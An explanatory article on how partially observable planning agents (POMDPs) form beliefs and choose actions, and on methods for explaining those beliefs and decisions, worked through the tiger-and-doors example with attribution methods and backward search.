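# Explaining the decisions of partially observable planning agents from their belief histories

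## How does an agent plan when it cannot see the whole situation?

A planning agent is a computer program, often one that controls a robot, that chooses what to do by predicting the likely results of its actions. Many such programs cannot observe everything relevant to the choice. Two corridors can look identical to a robot's sensors, and a system that plans medical treatment can observe only symptoms and test results. The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent that plans with a POMDP keeps a probability distribution, called its belief, over the situations it might be in. It updates the belief after every action and observation, and chooses its next action based on the reward it can expect under that belief. The survey chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists applications in robot navigation,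 object grasping, spoken dialogue, treatment planning and the management of invasive species.

The program holds the agent's belief and expected rewards in memory as explicit numbers, which makes the agent's decisions unusually easy to explain. If the program saved those numbers, someone who asks why the robot turned left can look up what it believed and which futures its planner considered. How much this explains depends on where the numbers come from.

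### The parts of the model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the POMDP from operations research into artificial intelligence and illustrated it with a toy problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It may open a door straight away or listen first, but listening costs a little, and sometimes the agent hears the tiger on the wrong side. The numerical examples below use a simplified version of this problem, which has all the parts of any POMDP:

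- A set of states, the situations the world can be in. Here there are two, tiger on the left and tiger on the right.
- A set of actions: listen, open the left door, open the right door.
- A transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The tiger does not move, so listening leaves the state as it was. Opening a door ends the episode.
- A reward function $R(s,a)$. Listening costs 1, the safe door gives 10 and the tiger's door gives −100.
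- A set of observations and an observation model $O(o \mid a,s')$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.
- A discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.95. A reward that arrives one step later counts for 0.95 of its size.
- An initial belief, here 0.5 for each door.

"Markov" in the name means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In the textbook version of the tiger problem, after the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the game continues. Ending the episode instead shortens the arithmetic but slightly changes the best policy.

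### From history to belief

The agent never sees the state. What it has is its history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received: listened, heard the tiger on the left, listened again, heard it on the left again. The belief $b(s)$ is the probability of each state given that history. The agent does not need to go back over the whole record at every step, because Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$, the latest action $a$ and the latest observation $o$ into the new belief $b'$:

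$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s')\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum predicts the new state by combining where the action would have led from each state the agent might have been in. Multiplying by $O$ corrects this prediction by giving more weight to the states in which the actual observation was likely. Dividing by $P(o \mid b,a)$, the total probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

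The tiger stays put, which makes the prediction step trivial, so another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples shows that step better. A robot is in a row of four cells, and the third is the goal. It can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look the same, and it starts out thinking each of those three equally likely. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise it goes west. If a wall at the end of the row blocks the move, it stays where it is. Prediction gives the four cells probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot then does not see the goal, so the correction sets the third cell to zero, and normalising gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, it is fairly sure that it is in the last cell, with probability 0.74.

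In the tiger problem, only the correction step matters. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, then listens and hears it on the left. The two products are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for the left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the right, and normalising gives 0.85 for the left. A second sound from the left raises this to 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the two sounds would have cancelled out and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

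### Why the belief is enough

An agent can discard its history and plan from its belief $b$, the probability it assigns to each state, without choosing a worse plan. For any plan, including one that branches on future observations, the expected reward from state $s$ depends on $s$ and not on anything earlier, by the Markov property. Since the agent does not know $s$, it values the plan at the average of these rewards, weighted by $b(s)$. The history affects that average only through $b$, so two histories that lead to the same belief give every plan the same value, and the same plan is best after either one.

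Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this in a theorem, which states that a rule based on the belief can match the best value that any rule based on the full history can reach. The belief-based rule is allowed to change over time and choose at random.

Planning from only part of the information in a belief does not work in general. Kaelbling and colleagues reject acting on the single most probable state, because an agent that does so cannot tell when it is lost and should look for a landmark. Tracking the probability of each feature separately can also fail. In *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) give the example of two cells that may each hide an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied. Under the other, either both are occupied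 or neither is. Each cell has a one-half chance of being occupied under both beliefs, but an action rewarded only when both cells are occupied has no value under the first belief and some value under the second.

The argument also needs the model to be right. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that their construction looks odd, since the agent seems to collect reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Their answer is that an agent with a correct model holds beliefs that match the true chances, so the reward it expects is the reward it will get on average. (Many agents hold no explicit belief at all: deep reinforcement learning compresses the history into a learned vector, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, and agents that run on language models often just keep it as text, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes.)

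### Values and policies

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, including beliefs the agent will never hold. The value of a belief, $V(b)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts from $b$ and follows the policy. The action value $Q(b,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ now, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from the next step on:

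$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The best policy takes the action with the highest $Q$, so its value is $V(b) = \max_a Q(b,a)$.

In the tiger problem every reachable belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. For a lead on the left, solving the equations gives these values under the best policy:

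| Lead on the left | Belief in "tiger left" | Q(listen) | Q(open right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 3.77 | −45.00 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 5.02 | −6.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 7.22 | 6.68 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 8.01 | 9.40 |

In the third row, the agent is 97% sure that the right-hand door is safe, and opening it has a good expected reward, but the best policy is still to listen once more. With probability 0.83 the next sound comes from the left again, and the agent moves to a belief with value 9.40. With probability 0.17 it falls back to a belief with value 5.02. Discounting the average of the two by 0.95 and subtracting the penalty for listening gives listening a value of 7.22. This calculation includes no separate bonus for gathering information. A POMDP evaluates actions that gather information in the same way as actions that change the world, and listening is best here only because a better-informed choice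 of door has a higher expected reward.

So the best policy opens a door once one side leads by three. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, a lead of two is enough, because a new round follows every opened door and each extra moment of listening therefore delays all the later rewards too.

### Solving the problem in advance

The simplest policy covers a single remaining decision. Opening the right-hand door is worth 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. That pair of numbers, one per state, is an alpha-vector. Opening the left-hand door has the vector (−100, 10), and listening has (−1, −1). The agent values each option by averaging the entries of the option's vector, weighted by the belief's probabilities. Each option's value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the tiger is on the left, and $V$ is the highest line at each point. Listening is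 best when that probability is between 0.10 and 0.90, and opening a door is best outside that range.

Longer horizons work the same way, except that each vector now belongs to a policy tree, which specifies a first action, then a further action for each possible observation, and so on. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik showed that with finitely many steps left, the optimal value always has this shape, a convex surface of flat pieces. The difficulty is the number of trees. The two-step version of the textbook tiger problem has 27 candidates, built from the three one-step options, and five of them are each best for some belief. Without a fixed last step, the surface may need infinitely many pieces, so planners use an approximation.

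A solved policy can also take the form of a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of memory states, or nodes. Each node specifies an action, and each observation determines the next node, so an agent running the controller doesn't need to update a belief. Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, explains that each alpha-vector is paired with an action and, for each observation, a successor vector, so vectors can become nodes. In the simplified tiger problem, the controller counts how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Five nodes listen, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right, and two more open the doors.

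It is hard to guess from a problem's size how many nodes its controller needs. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the lead the agent needs before it opens a door rose from two to five. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* that some problems have no optimal controller of finite size, so engineers often restrict the search to finite memory from the start. In their maze example, a mouse perceives little more than which ways are open, so many cells look alike, but a controller with two nodes still gets it to the cheese.

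### Planning during action

Computing a whole policy in advance is often infeasible. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) cites the standard results that exact solution is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon, which in practice rules out a fast general method, and undecidable for an infinite one, which means that no algorithm solves every case. An agent can instead plan only from its current belief, act, and plan again. Silver and Veness introduced the best-known planner of this kind, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

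POMCP approximates the belief with a particle filter, a finite set of sampled states, or particles. Suppose the set holds 1,000 particles, 500 with the tiger on each side, and the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. POMCP repeatedly draws a particle at random, simulates listening, and keeps the result only if the simulated sound also comes from the left. It keeps 85% of the draws with the tiger on the left and 15% of those with the tiger on the right. Once it has kept 1,000 particles, about 850 have the tiger on the left, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule. The approximation approaches the exact belief as the number of particles grows, but it can be very inaccurate when the set is small.

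To choose an action, POMCP builds a search tree in which each node is a possible continuation of the real history. Every simulation starts from a state drawn from the current particles. Inside the tree it picks the action with the highest score

$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

where $V(ha)$ is the average return so far of action $a$ after history $h$, the $N$s count visits, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Once a simulation leaves the tree it continues with a simple default rule, such as random actions. POMCP then adds one new node and updates the averages along the path. When time runs out the agent takes the action with the highest average. The real observation picks out one branch, whose node becomes the root of the next search, and POMCP deletes everything else.

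Silver and Veness proved that the planner's values converge to the optimal ones for a finite horizon if the starting belief is correct. They also ran the planner on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states. Later planners, such as POMCPOW, DESPOT and the BetaZero system that Solinas and colleagues use as a comparison, sample states and estimate values differently but also search forward from a belief.

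### Two questions to ask of the agent

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, reduce what people ask about a plan to "why this one?" and "why not that other one?". When the agent cannot see the state, the first question is why it believes what it does, because its action depends on a belief that the person asking may not share. "Why did you listen again?" may mean "why was listening better than opening the door?" or "why were you only 97% sure?".

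The question about the action can be answered without the history. The formula for $Q(b,a)$ uses only the present belief and the model, so the third row of the table holds for any agent whose belief is 0.97, whatever it heard earlier. The answer does have to cover what comes after the action, though. Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that pointing to the input features behind an action leaves out how the action serves the long-term objective and how the agent expects to deal with what follows.

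The question about the belief is different, because the history can't be recovered from the belief. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being there, and so does an agent that has heard left, right, left, left. Both will listen again for the same reasons, but only the second has met contrary evidence, and the number 0.97 doesn't show this. A planner needs only its current belief to choose its next action, so it can discard its history, but the belief can't be explained without that history. Answering the question therefore requires making the program store its old beliefs.

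## Why does the agent believe what it believes?

A useful explanation of a belief picks out the few observations and actions responsible for it. A program that stores its belief history could replay all of it, but a robot that updates its belief ten times a second makes 6,000 updates in ten minutes, and most of them will have nothing to do with the question. Selecting the relevant ones requires some measure of how much each observation or action contributed to the belief. The simplest problems have an exact measure, but once the world can change between observations, we have to choose how to divide the credit.

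### Unrolling the belief update

The update computes each belief from the one before. Substituting it into itself, step after step, expresses the belief at time $t$ in terms of the initial belief and the whole history:

$$b_t(s_t) \;\propto \sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}} b_0(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t} T(s_k \mid s_{k-1},a_k)\,O(o_k \mid a_k,s_k)$$

Each term of the sum belongs to one path that the world could have taken through its states. The initial belief $b_0$ weights the start of the path, the $T$ factors weight its moves, and the $O$ factors weight how well it fits what the agent observed. The agent's belief in a state is the share of the total weight that belongs to paths ending there. (The sign $\propto$ stands for the missing division by that total.)

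Actions appear twice in this formula because an action can both change the world and determine what the agent observes. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) call these ontic and epistemic effects, and treat every action as a combination of a purely ontic action and a purely epistemic one. Listening for the tiger is purely epistemic. A purely ontic action gives no feedback, so the agent can predict before acting what it will believe afterwards.

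The two effects can be hard to separate. When the robot in the row of four cells first tries to move east, the move lowers its probability for the last cell from 0.33 to 0.30, and failing to see the goal then raises it to 0.45. That increase depends on the move as well as the observation. If the robot had stood still, failing to see the goal would not have changed its belief, because it already knew that it wasn't in the goal cell.

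The unrolled formula describes a Bayesian network, a graph whose links show which random variables depend directly on which others. Researchers were explaining the conclusions of such networks, mostly medical diagnoses, well before anyone tried to explain POMDP agents. Lacave and Díez's *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* sorts the methods published by 2002 by whether they explain the evidence, the model or the reasoning. It also distinguishes a micro level, which covers one variable and its neighbours, from a macro level, which follows whole chains from the evidence to the conclusion. In a belief history, the micro level is a single update and the macro level is the full record.

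Sember and Zukerman's micro-level method, which Lacave and Díez describe, fits the belief update almost exactly. It splits a variable's probability into support from its causes and support from its effects, which in a POMDP are the prediction step and the observation. The method assumes that people expect a belief to follow its causal support, and when it doesn't, the explanation identifies what caused the deviation. For the robot, the explanation would point to the missing goal, since the move alone would have made the last cell less likely. The method requires a network without loops. A history with one state variable per step meets this requirement, but one whose state has several interacting features usually doesn't.

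### Adding up the evidence

The formula becomes much simpler if the state never changes. Only paths that stay in one state have any weight, so the sum disappears, and the belief in each state is proportional to its initial probability times the probability of every observation in that state. With two hypotheses, tiger left ($L$) and tiger right ($R$), dividing one belief by the other cancels the unknown total, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

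$$\log\frac{b_t(L)}{b_t(R)} = \log\frac{b_0(L)}{b_0(R)} + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\log\frac{O(o_k \mid a_k,L)}{O(o_k \mid a_k,R)}$$

The quantity on the left is the log-odds of $L$. Each observation adds a fixed amount to it, which statisticians call its weight of evidence. A sound from the left adds $\log(0.85/0.15) = 1.735$, and a sound from the right subtracts the same amount. The initial belief of 0.5 contributes zero. Log-odds of $x$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

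Two sounds from the left give log-odds of 3.469, or a probability of 0.970. If a third sound comes from the right, the log-odds return to 1.735 and the probability to 0.85, the same as after a single sound from the left. Listing the weights shows whether the agent has one piece of evidence or three that partly conflict.

The weights also explain a result from the first section that looked arbitrary. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the lead the agent needed before opening a door rose from two sounds to five. At 65% reliability, each sound has a weight of 0.619, so five add up to 3.10. Two sounds at 85% add up to 3.47, so the agent requires about the same total weight in both cases.

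In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, disputed a claim once made by developers of rule-based expert systems, that probabilistic reasoning was difficult or impossible to explain. They cited a 1980s system for diagnosing dyspepsia that showed doctors a table of the factors for and against its conclusion. Their own program, INSITE, works on any Bayesian network. It lists the findings that support a conclusion and those that conflict with it, identifies the most influential finding, and traces the chains through which each finding affects the conclusion.

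If an agent updates its belief exactly, the list of weights is a faithful explanation because those weights produced the belief. The weights may still be inaccurate. The tiger model assumes that each sound is wrong independently of the others. If an echo in the hallway can make two sounds in a row wrong, the second sound from the left should add much less than 1.735, but the agent still adds the full amount.

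A person reading the explanation may notice such a mistake. Suermondt and Cooper found weak evidence of this in a pilot study with 13 anaesthesia residents and medical students. Each participant judged ten surgical cases with the help of a network, and received INSITE's explanations for half of the cases. Participants rated the network's model as too simple in 24 of 65 case readings with explanations and 14 of 64 without (p = 0.10), although the network was the same. The researchers had chosen only cases that the network diagnosed correctly, so the study couldn't test whether explanations would expose a wrong conclusion.

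### Three ways to assign credit

Few people think in log-odds, so someone who sees that the belief rose from 0.5 to 0.85 after left, left, right will probably want to know how much of the 0.35 increase came from each sound. One method, deletion, removes a sound, recomputes the belief, and reports the difference. Another, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, adds the sounds one at a time in every possible order and credits each sound with the average change it makes.

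| Method | First "left" | Second "left" | "Right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weight | +1.735 | +1.735 | −1.735 | +1.735 |
| Deletion, in probability | +0.350 | +0.350 | −0.120 | +0.580 |
| Shapley value, in probability | +0.312 | +0.312 | −0.273 | +0.350 |

The two probability methods give different values for the sound from the right. Deleting it leaves two sounds from the left and raises the belief from 0.85 to 0.970, so the deletion method gives it −0.120. The Shapley method averages its effect over all orders of the three sounds. The sound lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.15 when it comes first, from 0.85 to 0.5 when it comes second, and from 0.970 to 0.85 when it comes third. The average of −0.350, −0.350 and −0.120 is −0.273.

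Deletion answers a clear question about what the agent would believe without a particular sound. However, its results don't add up to the actual change in belief, and it gives too little credit to redundant evidence. If the agent has heard left twice, deleting either sound still leaves a belief of 0.85, so each gets credit for 0.12 although together they raised the belief by 0.47. An agent forced to listen to ten sounds in a row from the left would be almost certain, yet deleting any one of them would change its belief by less than one part in a million, so deletion would give almost no credit to any of the sounds.

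Shapley values always add up to the total change in belief, but computing them exactly requires the belief for every subset of the observations. For 20 observations, that means about a million recomputations, compared with 20 for deletion and none for the log-odds weights. Shapley values also average over beliefs the agent never held, such as the 0.15 it would have had after hearing only the last sound.

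All three methods give the same weights if they measure the change in log-odds instead of probability. Each sound then gets 1.735 toward one hypothesis or the other, because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount no matter what else the agent has heard. The differences in the table therefore come only from the probability scale, which is compressed near 0 and 1. When there are two hypotheses and the state doesn't change, the log-odds weights explain the belief better, but an explanation can also include the probabilities for readers who want them.

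With three or more hypotheses, the sum still works for any pair, but an observation no longer has one fixed weight for a hypothesis against all its rivals together. For example, if the robot doesn't see the goal, this rules out the third cell, where the goal is, but doesn't distinguish the second cell from the fourth. How much it supports the fourth cell overall depends on how probable the third cell was beforehand. An explainer therefore has to name the rival, because "why the fourth cell and not the third?" has a different answer from "why the fourth cell and not the second?".

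### When the tiger can move

Now let the tiger switch doors with probability 0.1 between one sound and the next. Before each new sound, the prediction step replaces the belief $b$ in "tiger left" by $0.9b + 0.1(1-b)$, which pulls it towards 0.5. The order of the sounds now matters:

| Sounds, in order | Tiger stays put | Tiger may switch |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Left, right, left | 0.85 | 0.80 |
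| Right, left, left | 0.85 | 0.89 |

An explanation that only counts two sounds for the left and one for the right would fit all three rows equally well. For the first row, following the log-odds step by step shows where the evidence went:

| Step | Change in log-odds | Belief in "tiger left" |
|---|---|---|
| Hears left | +1.735 | 0.850 |
| Tiger may switch | −0.469 | 0.780 |
| Hears left | +1.735 | 0.953 |
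| Tiger may switch | −1.168 | 0.862 |
| Hears right | −1.735 | 0.524 |

The three sounds have the same weights as before. The possible switches have removed another 1.637, and the amount each one removes depends on how confident the agent is at that moment. The second switch removes more than twice as much as the first because the second sound from the left had made the agent more confident. The formula doesn't determine whether the explanation should subtract that loss from the second sound, the first, or neither. Keeping the switches on separate lines is the most honest option and works well for a short history, but it doesn't give each observation its own total.

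Deletion and Shapley values both give the earlier of two identical sounds less credit, provided that the explainer removes only the sound and keeps the time step in which the tiger may have moved. For the sounds left, left, right, deletion gives +0.14, +0.21 and −0.34, and the Shapley values are +0.16, +0.22 and −0.36.

This fading makes long histories easier to explain, because a program can leave out old observations and state the largest error this could cause. If two agents differ only in whether they heard one particular sound, each possible switch shrinks the gap between their log-odds by at least a fifth. Later sounds don't change the gap because they add the same amount to both. After 20 possible switches, a sound that originally changed the log-odds by 1.735 can change them by at most 0.02, or about half a percentage point of probability. If the tiger never moves, the program can't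 drop old sounds this way, because the first sound affects the belief as much as the last.

When an agent approximates its belief with a particle filter, a small deletion effect may be only sampling noise. With 1,000 particles drawn independently, for example, a belief of 0.85 varies by about 0.01 between runs.

### Past beliefs and beliefs about the past

"What did the agent believe after the first sound?" has two meanings once more sounds have arrived. Filtering gives the belief the agent held at the time, based on what it had observed so far. Smoothing gives the belief it now has about that earlier moment, using everything it has observed since. The smoothed belief in state $s$ at step $k$ is proportional to $b_k(s)\,\beta_k(s)$, where $\beta_k(s)$ is the probability of all the later observations if the state at step $k$ was $s$. A program computes $\beta$ by working backwards from the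 last step:

$$\beta_{k-1}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_k)\,O(o_k \mid a_k,s')\,\beta_k(s'), \qquad \beta_t(s)=1$$

If the tiger may switch sides and the agent hears it on the right, then twice on the left, the agent's belief in "tiger left" after the first sound is 0.15. The two later sounds have a probability of 0.600 if the tiger was on the left at the time of the first sound and 0.096 if it was on the right. Weighting these by 0.15 and 0.85 gives 0.090 and 0.082, so after all three sounds the agent assigns a probability of 0.52 to the tiger having been on the left at the first.

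Only the filtered belief explains a past action. In the original problem, where the tiger stays put, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice believes with probability 0.970 that it is there, and listens again. It hears the tiger on the left a third time and opens the right-hand door. A program that used the smoothed belief to explain the third listen would report 0.995 for the moment of that decision. At 0.995, opening the door is worth 9.40 and listening 8.01, so the agent would appear to have made a mistake. At 0.970, the belief it actually had, listening was the better choice, worth 7.22 against 6.68 for opening the door.

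Smoothing and abduction are the right tools for finding out what happened, for instance whether a sensor failed before an accident. Abduction, which Lacave and Díez classify as explaining the evidence, looks for the most probable values of everything the agent couldn't see. After the sounds right, left, left, the most probable path has the tiger on the left throughout, which means the first sound was wrong. This path has a probability of only 51%. In the next most probable path, at 32%, the first sound was right and the tiger then moved. Reporting only the most probable path would hide a serious alternative, and Lacave and Díez point out that abductive methods don't show why one explanation is more probable than another.

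Sometimes a later observation should overturn an agent's initial assumption. Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, study this without probabilities, using an example with litmus paper. An agent dips the paper into a beaker and sees it turn red, so it concludes that the beaker contains acid and did before the dip. In a harder version, the paper stays white, and the sensible reaction is to give up the initial assumption that it was litmus paper. Hunter and Delgrande handle such cases by turning every observation into a condition on the initial beliefs and then working forwards again. They assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions did.

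A POMDP agent can conclude by ordinary filtering that it is looking at plain paper if its states include that possibility and its initial belief gives it some probability. If the initial probability is zero, no observation can raise it, and seeing white paper makes the belief update divide by zero. The prior belongs in the explanation even when it adds nothing to the log-odds, because it determines which conclusions the agent could reach.

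### Working backwards from a belief

All the methods so far start from a stored history. Without one, an investigator can still ask which histories could have led to a given belief. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use the term "postdiction" for reasoning from a later belief back to an earlier one. They note that with probabilities, more than one earlier belief may be possible even if the action is known.

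The policy helps narrow down which sounds could have led to a belief. A belief of 0.970 could come from two sounds from the left, or from three from the left and one from the right in any order. But an agent following the best policy can't have heard left, left, left, right, because it would have opened a door after the third sound.

Yildiz, Yel and colleagues (2026), in *Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search*, automate this kind of reasoning for larger problems. They start from an outcome that the designers want to avoid, such as a collision, and build a tree of the beliefs that could have come before it. Each backward step has four parts:

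- Draw an observation that the agent could have just received, with likelier ones drawn more often.
- Choose the action before it, using a score like POMCP's that balances promising branches against rarely tried ones.
- Find the earlier beliefs at which the policy would choose this action and from which the observation leads as closely as possible to the later belief.
- Draw one of these beliefs and repeat from there.

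The third part depends on the form of the policy. If the policy consists of alpha-vectors, the condition that it chooses a given action is a set of linear inequalities on the belief, so a standard solver can find the earlier beliefs with a linear program. The method therefore needs a known transition and observation model, a policy in alpha-vector form and, in its basic version, an end state that the agent can observe with certainty. It also takes far more computation than replaying a log, because each backward step requires solving a small linear program to set how likely the observation has to be, solving a larger one to find the earlier beliefs, and searching all the corners of the solution region.

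In an 8 × 8 grid where moves succeed 70% of the time and the agent observes its true position 90% of the time, Yildiz and colleagues built a tree of 896 beliefs going back ten steps. For each belief, they compared the tree's probability of reaching the chosen cell with the result of 100,000 forward simulations that followed the same actions and observations. The median error stayed below 1.5% at every step. They also applied the method to a simulated car turning left at a junction and traced collisions back over two seconds. For beliefs half a second before a collision, the median estimated probability of crashing was 20% under the original policy and 1.4% after they retrained the policy on the dangerous beliefs. The driving figures may be unreliable, because several of the published maxima are smaller than the medians in the same rows.

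The method counts only the histories in its tree, so its probabilities are lower bounds on the real danger. A lower bound can fall while the true risk rises through histories outside the tree. Yildiz and colleagues, who call the estimates conservative, are therefore wrong to argue that reducing the bound guarantees that the true risk doesn't increase. The tree is more reliable as an explanation, because it shows how an agent with this policy could come to hold a belief from which it crashes. Finding out which of those histories a particular car went through still requires the log.

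### Working backwards from an outcome

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) presents a different backward method, B-HXP, which searches a recorded history for the actions that mattered. The user chooses a predicate, a true-or-false statement about the state, that is true at the end of the history, such as "the agent won". An action's importance is the probability that the predicate will hold a fixed number of steps later, minus the average of that probability over the other actions the agent could have taken.

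Calculating this over a long history takes a great deal of computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. B-HXP starts with only the last few actions and picks the most important one. It then finds a small set of features of the state in which the agent took that action, such that most states sharing those features are at least as favourable to the predicate as that state. Those features become the new predicate, and B-HXP repeats the search on earlier actions.

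In an example by Saulières and colleagues, Bob is no longer hungry at the end of the day. The most important recent action is eating, and the features that mattered before he ate were his hunger and his full fridge. A search for what led to the full fridge finds his shopping trip, so the explanation can leave out that he also watched television and took a nap.

Redefining the predicate is a hard counting problem, so Saulières and colleagues estimated it in their experiments from at most ten sampled states per feature. Explaining a history of twelve actions took 2 seconds for an agent crossing a frozen lake, 10 seconds for Connect Four and 13 seconds for a group of drones. The results get worse further back in the history. On the frozen lake, the second new predicate fixed the agent's position, its previous position and a nearby hole, and all the actions examined against it scored close to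 zero. Saulières and colleagues concede that such predicates probably do little to explain why the agent won. In Connect Four, the second new predicate determined the entire board, though three of the four actions the method picked out did set up the winning diagonal.

B-HXP assumes that the agent sees the state, that its policy always chooses the same action in the same state, and that the transition probabilities are known. One could try to apply it to a POMDP by treating the belief as the state and choosing a predicate such as "the belief in tiger left is at least 0.95". If that belief is now 0.85 and the agent looks one step ahead, listening satisfies the predicate with probability 0.745, and opening a door ends the episode without satisfying it, so listening has an importance of 0.745. That score would be the same whether the next sound came from the left or from the right. It explains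 how listening allowed the agent to learn where the tiger was, but the weights of the sounds are still needed to explain what the agent learned from them.

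## Why did the agent take this action and not another?

A person who asks why an agent listened usually has another action in mind, such as opening the door. Researchers call this alternative the foil, and a contrastive explanation describes how the results of the two actions differ. A planner has already compared the two by estimating an action value $Q(b,a)$ for each. These estimates come from the predicted action paths in its search tree. There are usually far too many paths to report, and reporting only the most likely one fails for actions that gather information.

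### From the search tree to an explanation

A program can explain a decision from its search tree only if it saves the tree. Online planners normally don't save it, and *Tru-POMDP* (2025) notes that they may replan as often as once a second.

In planners of the POMCP family, such as the one in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025), each node holds a belief as well as its visit count and mean return. From these and the model, a program can build an explanation in four steps:

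- Read off $Q(b,a)$ for the chosen action and the foil from the mean returns just below the root.
- Calculate the immediate reward of each action, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, and subtract it from $Q(b,a)$. The remainder is the discounted future value.
- List the observations that could follow each action, with their probabilities $P(o \mid b,a)$. If the model doesn't give these directly, the share of visits to each branch approximates them.
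- For each observation, find the best action at the new belief, and continue until the episode ends or the explanation is long enough.

In a sampled tree, all these values are estimates. They also include simulations in which the planner tried poor follow-up actions, so they won't exactly match the branches in the explanation. The tiger problem is small enough to solve without sampling.

Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left and has two decisions left. Opening the right-hand door gives 10 with probability 0.85 and −100 with probability 0.15, an average of −6.5. The episode then ends, so there is no future value to add. (Opening the left-hand door is worth −83.5.) Listening has an immediate reward of −1, and what follows depends on the sound:

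| Next sound | Probability | New belief in "tiger left" | Best last action | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.745 | 0.970 | Open the right-hand door | 6.68 |
| Right | 0.255 | 0.500 | Listen | −1.00 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 4.72. Discounting it by 0.95 gives a future value of 4.48, and subtracting the penalty of 1 for listening gives a total of 3.48. Listening is therefore better than opening the right-hand door by 9.98.

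These figures depend on how far ahead the agent plans. With no limit on the number of decisions, listening at a belief of 0.85 is worth 5.02, and the agent would listen again at 0.970. With only one decision left, it opens the door at 0.970 because it would have no chance to act on another sound. An explanation should therefore include the planning horizon.

### Why a single path is not enough

In the most likely future, the agent listens, hears the tiger on the left again, and opens the right-hand door. A short explanation might report just the two actions, "listen, then open the right-hand door". But a fixed plan to take those actions whatever the agent hears is worth −1 + 0.95 × (−6.5) = −7.18, which is less than the −6.5 for opening the door straight away. Listening therefore looks like a mistake, even though it is the correct action.

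The fixed plan does badly because it pays for a sound and then ignores it. Before the agent listens, the two beliefs it might end up with average out to the one it already has: 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85. For any fixed continuation $p$ that is worth $V_p(s)$ in state $s$, this gives

$$\sum_o P(o \mid b,\text{listen}) \sum_s b_o(s)\,V_p(s) = \sum_s b(s)\,V_p(s)$$

where $b_o$ is the belief after sound $o$. On average, the continuation is worth exactly what it was worth before the sound, so listening has only added a cost and a delay. The agent gains something only if it can choose a different continuation for each sound. The gain from being able to do so is the value of the information.

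In the tiger problem, the branching plan's whole gain over the fixed plan comes from the less likely branch, where the agent hears a sound from the right. After a sound from the left, both plans open the right-hand door. After a sound from the right, the fixed plan still opens that door, which is worth −45, while the branching plan listens again, which is worth −1. Multiplying the difference of 44 by the branch's probability of 0.255 and discounting it gives 10.66, the entire gap between the plans' values of −7.18 and 3.48. The explanation that follows the most likely path therefore leaves out the branch that makes listening worthwhile.

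A fixed plan can also include the right action for the wrong reason. With two decisions, the best fixed plan is to listen twice, which has a value of −1.95. Listening is better than opening a door only because it avoids the tiger, so if the agent could wait without a penalty, waiting would be better than listening. The branching plan would be better than waiting too, because its value is above zero.

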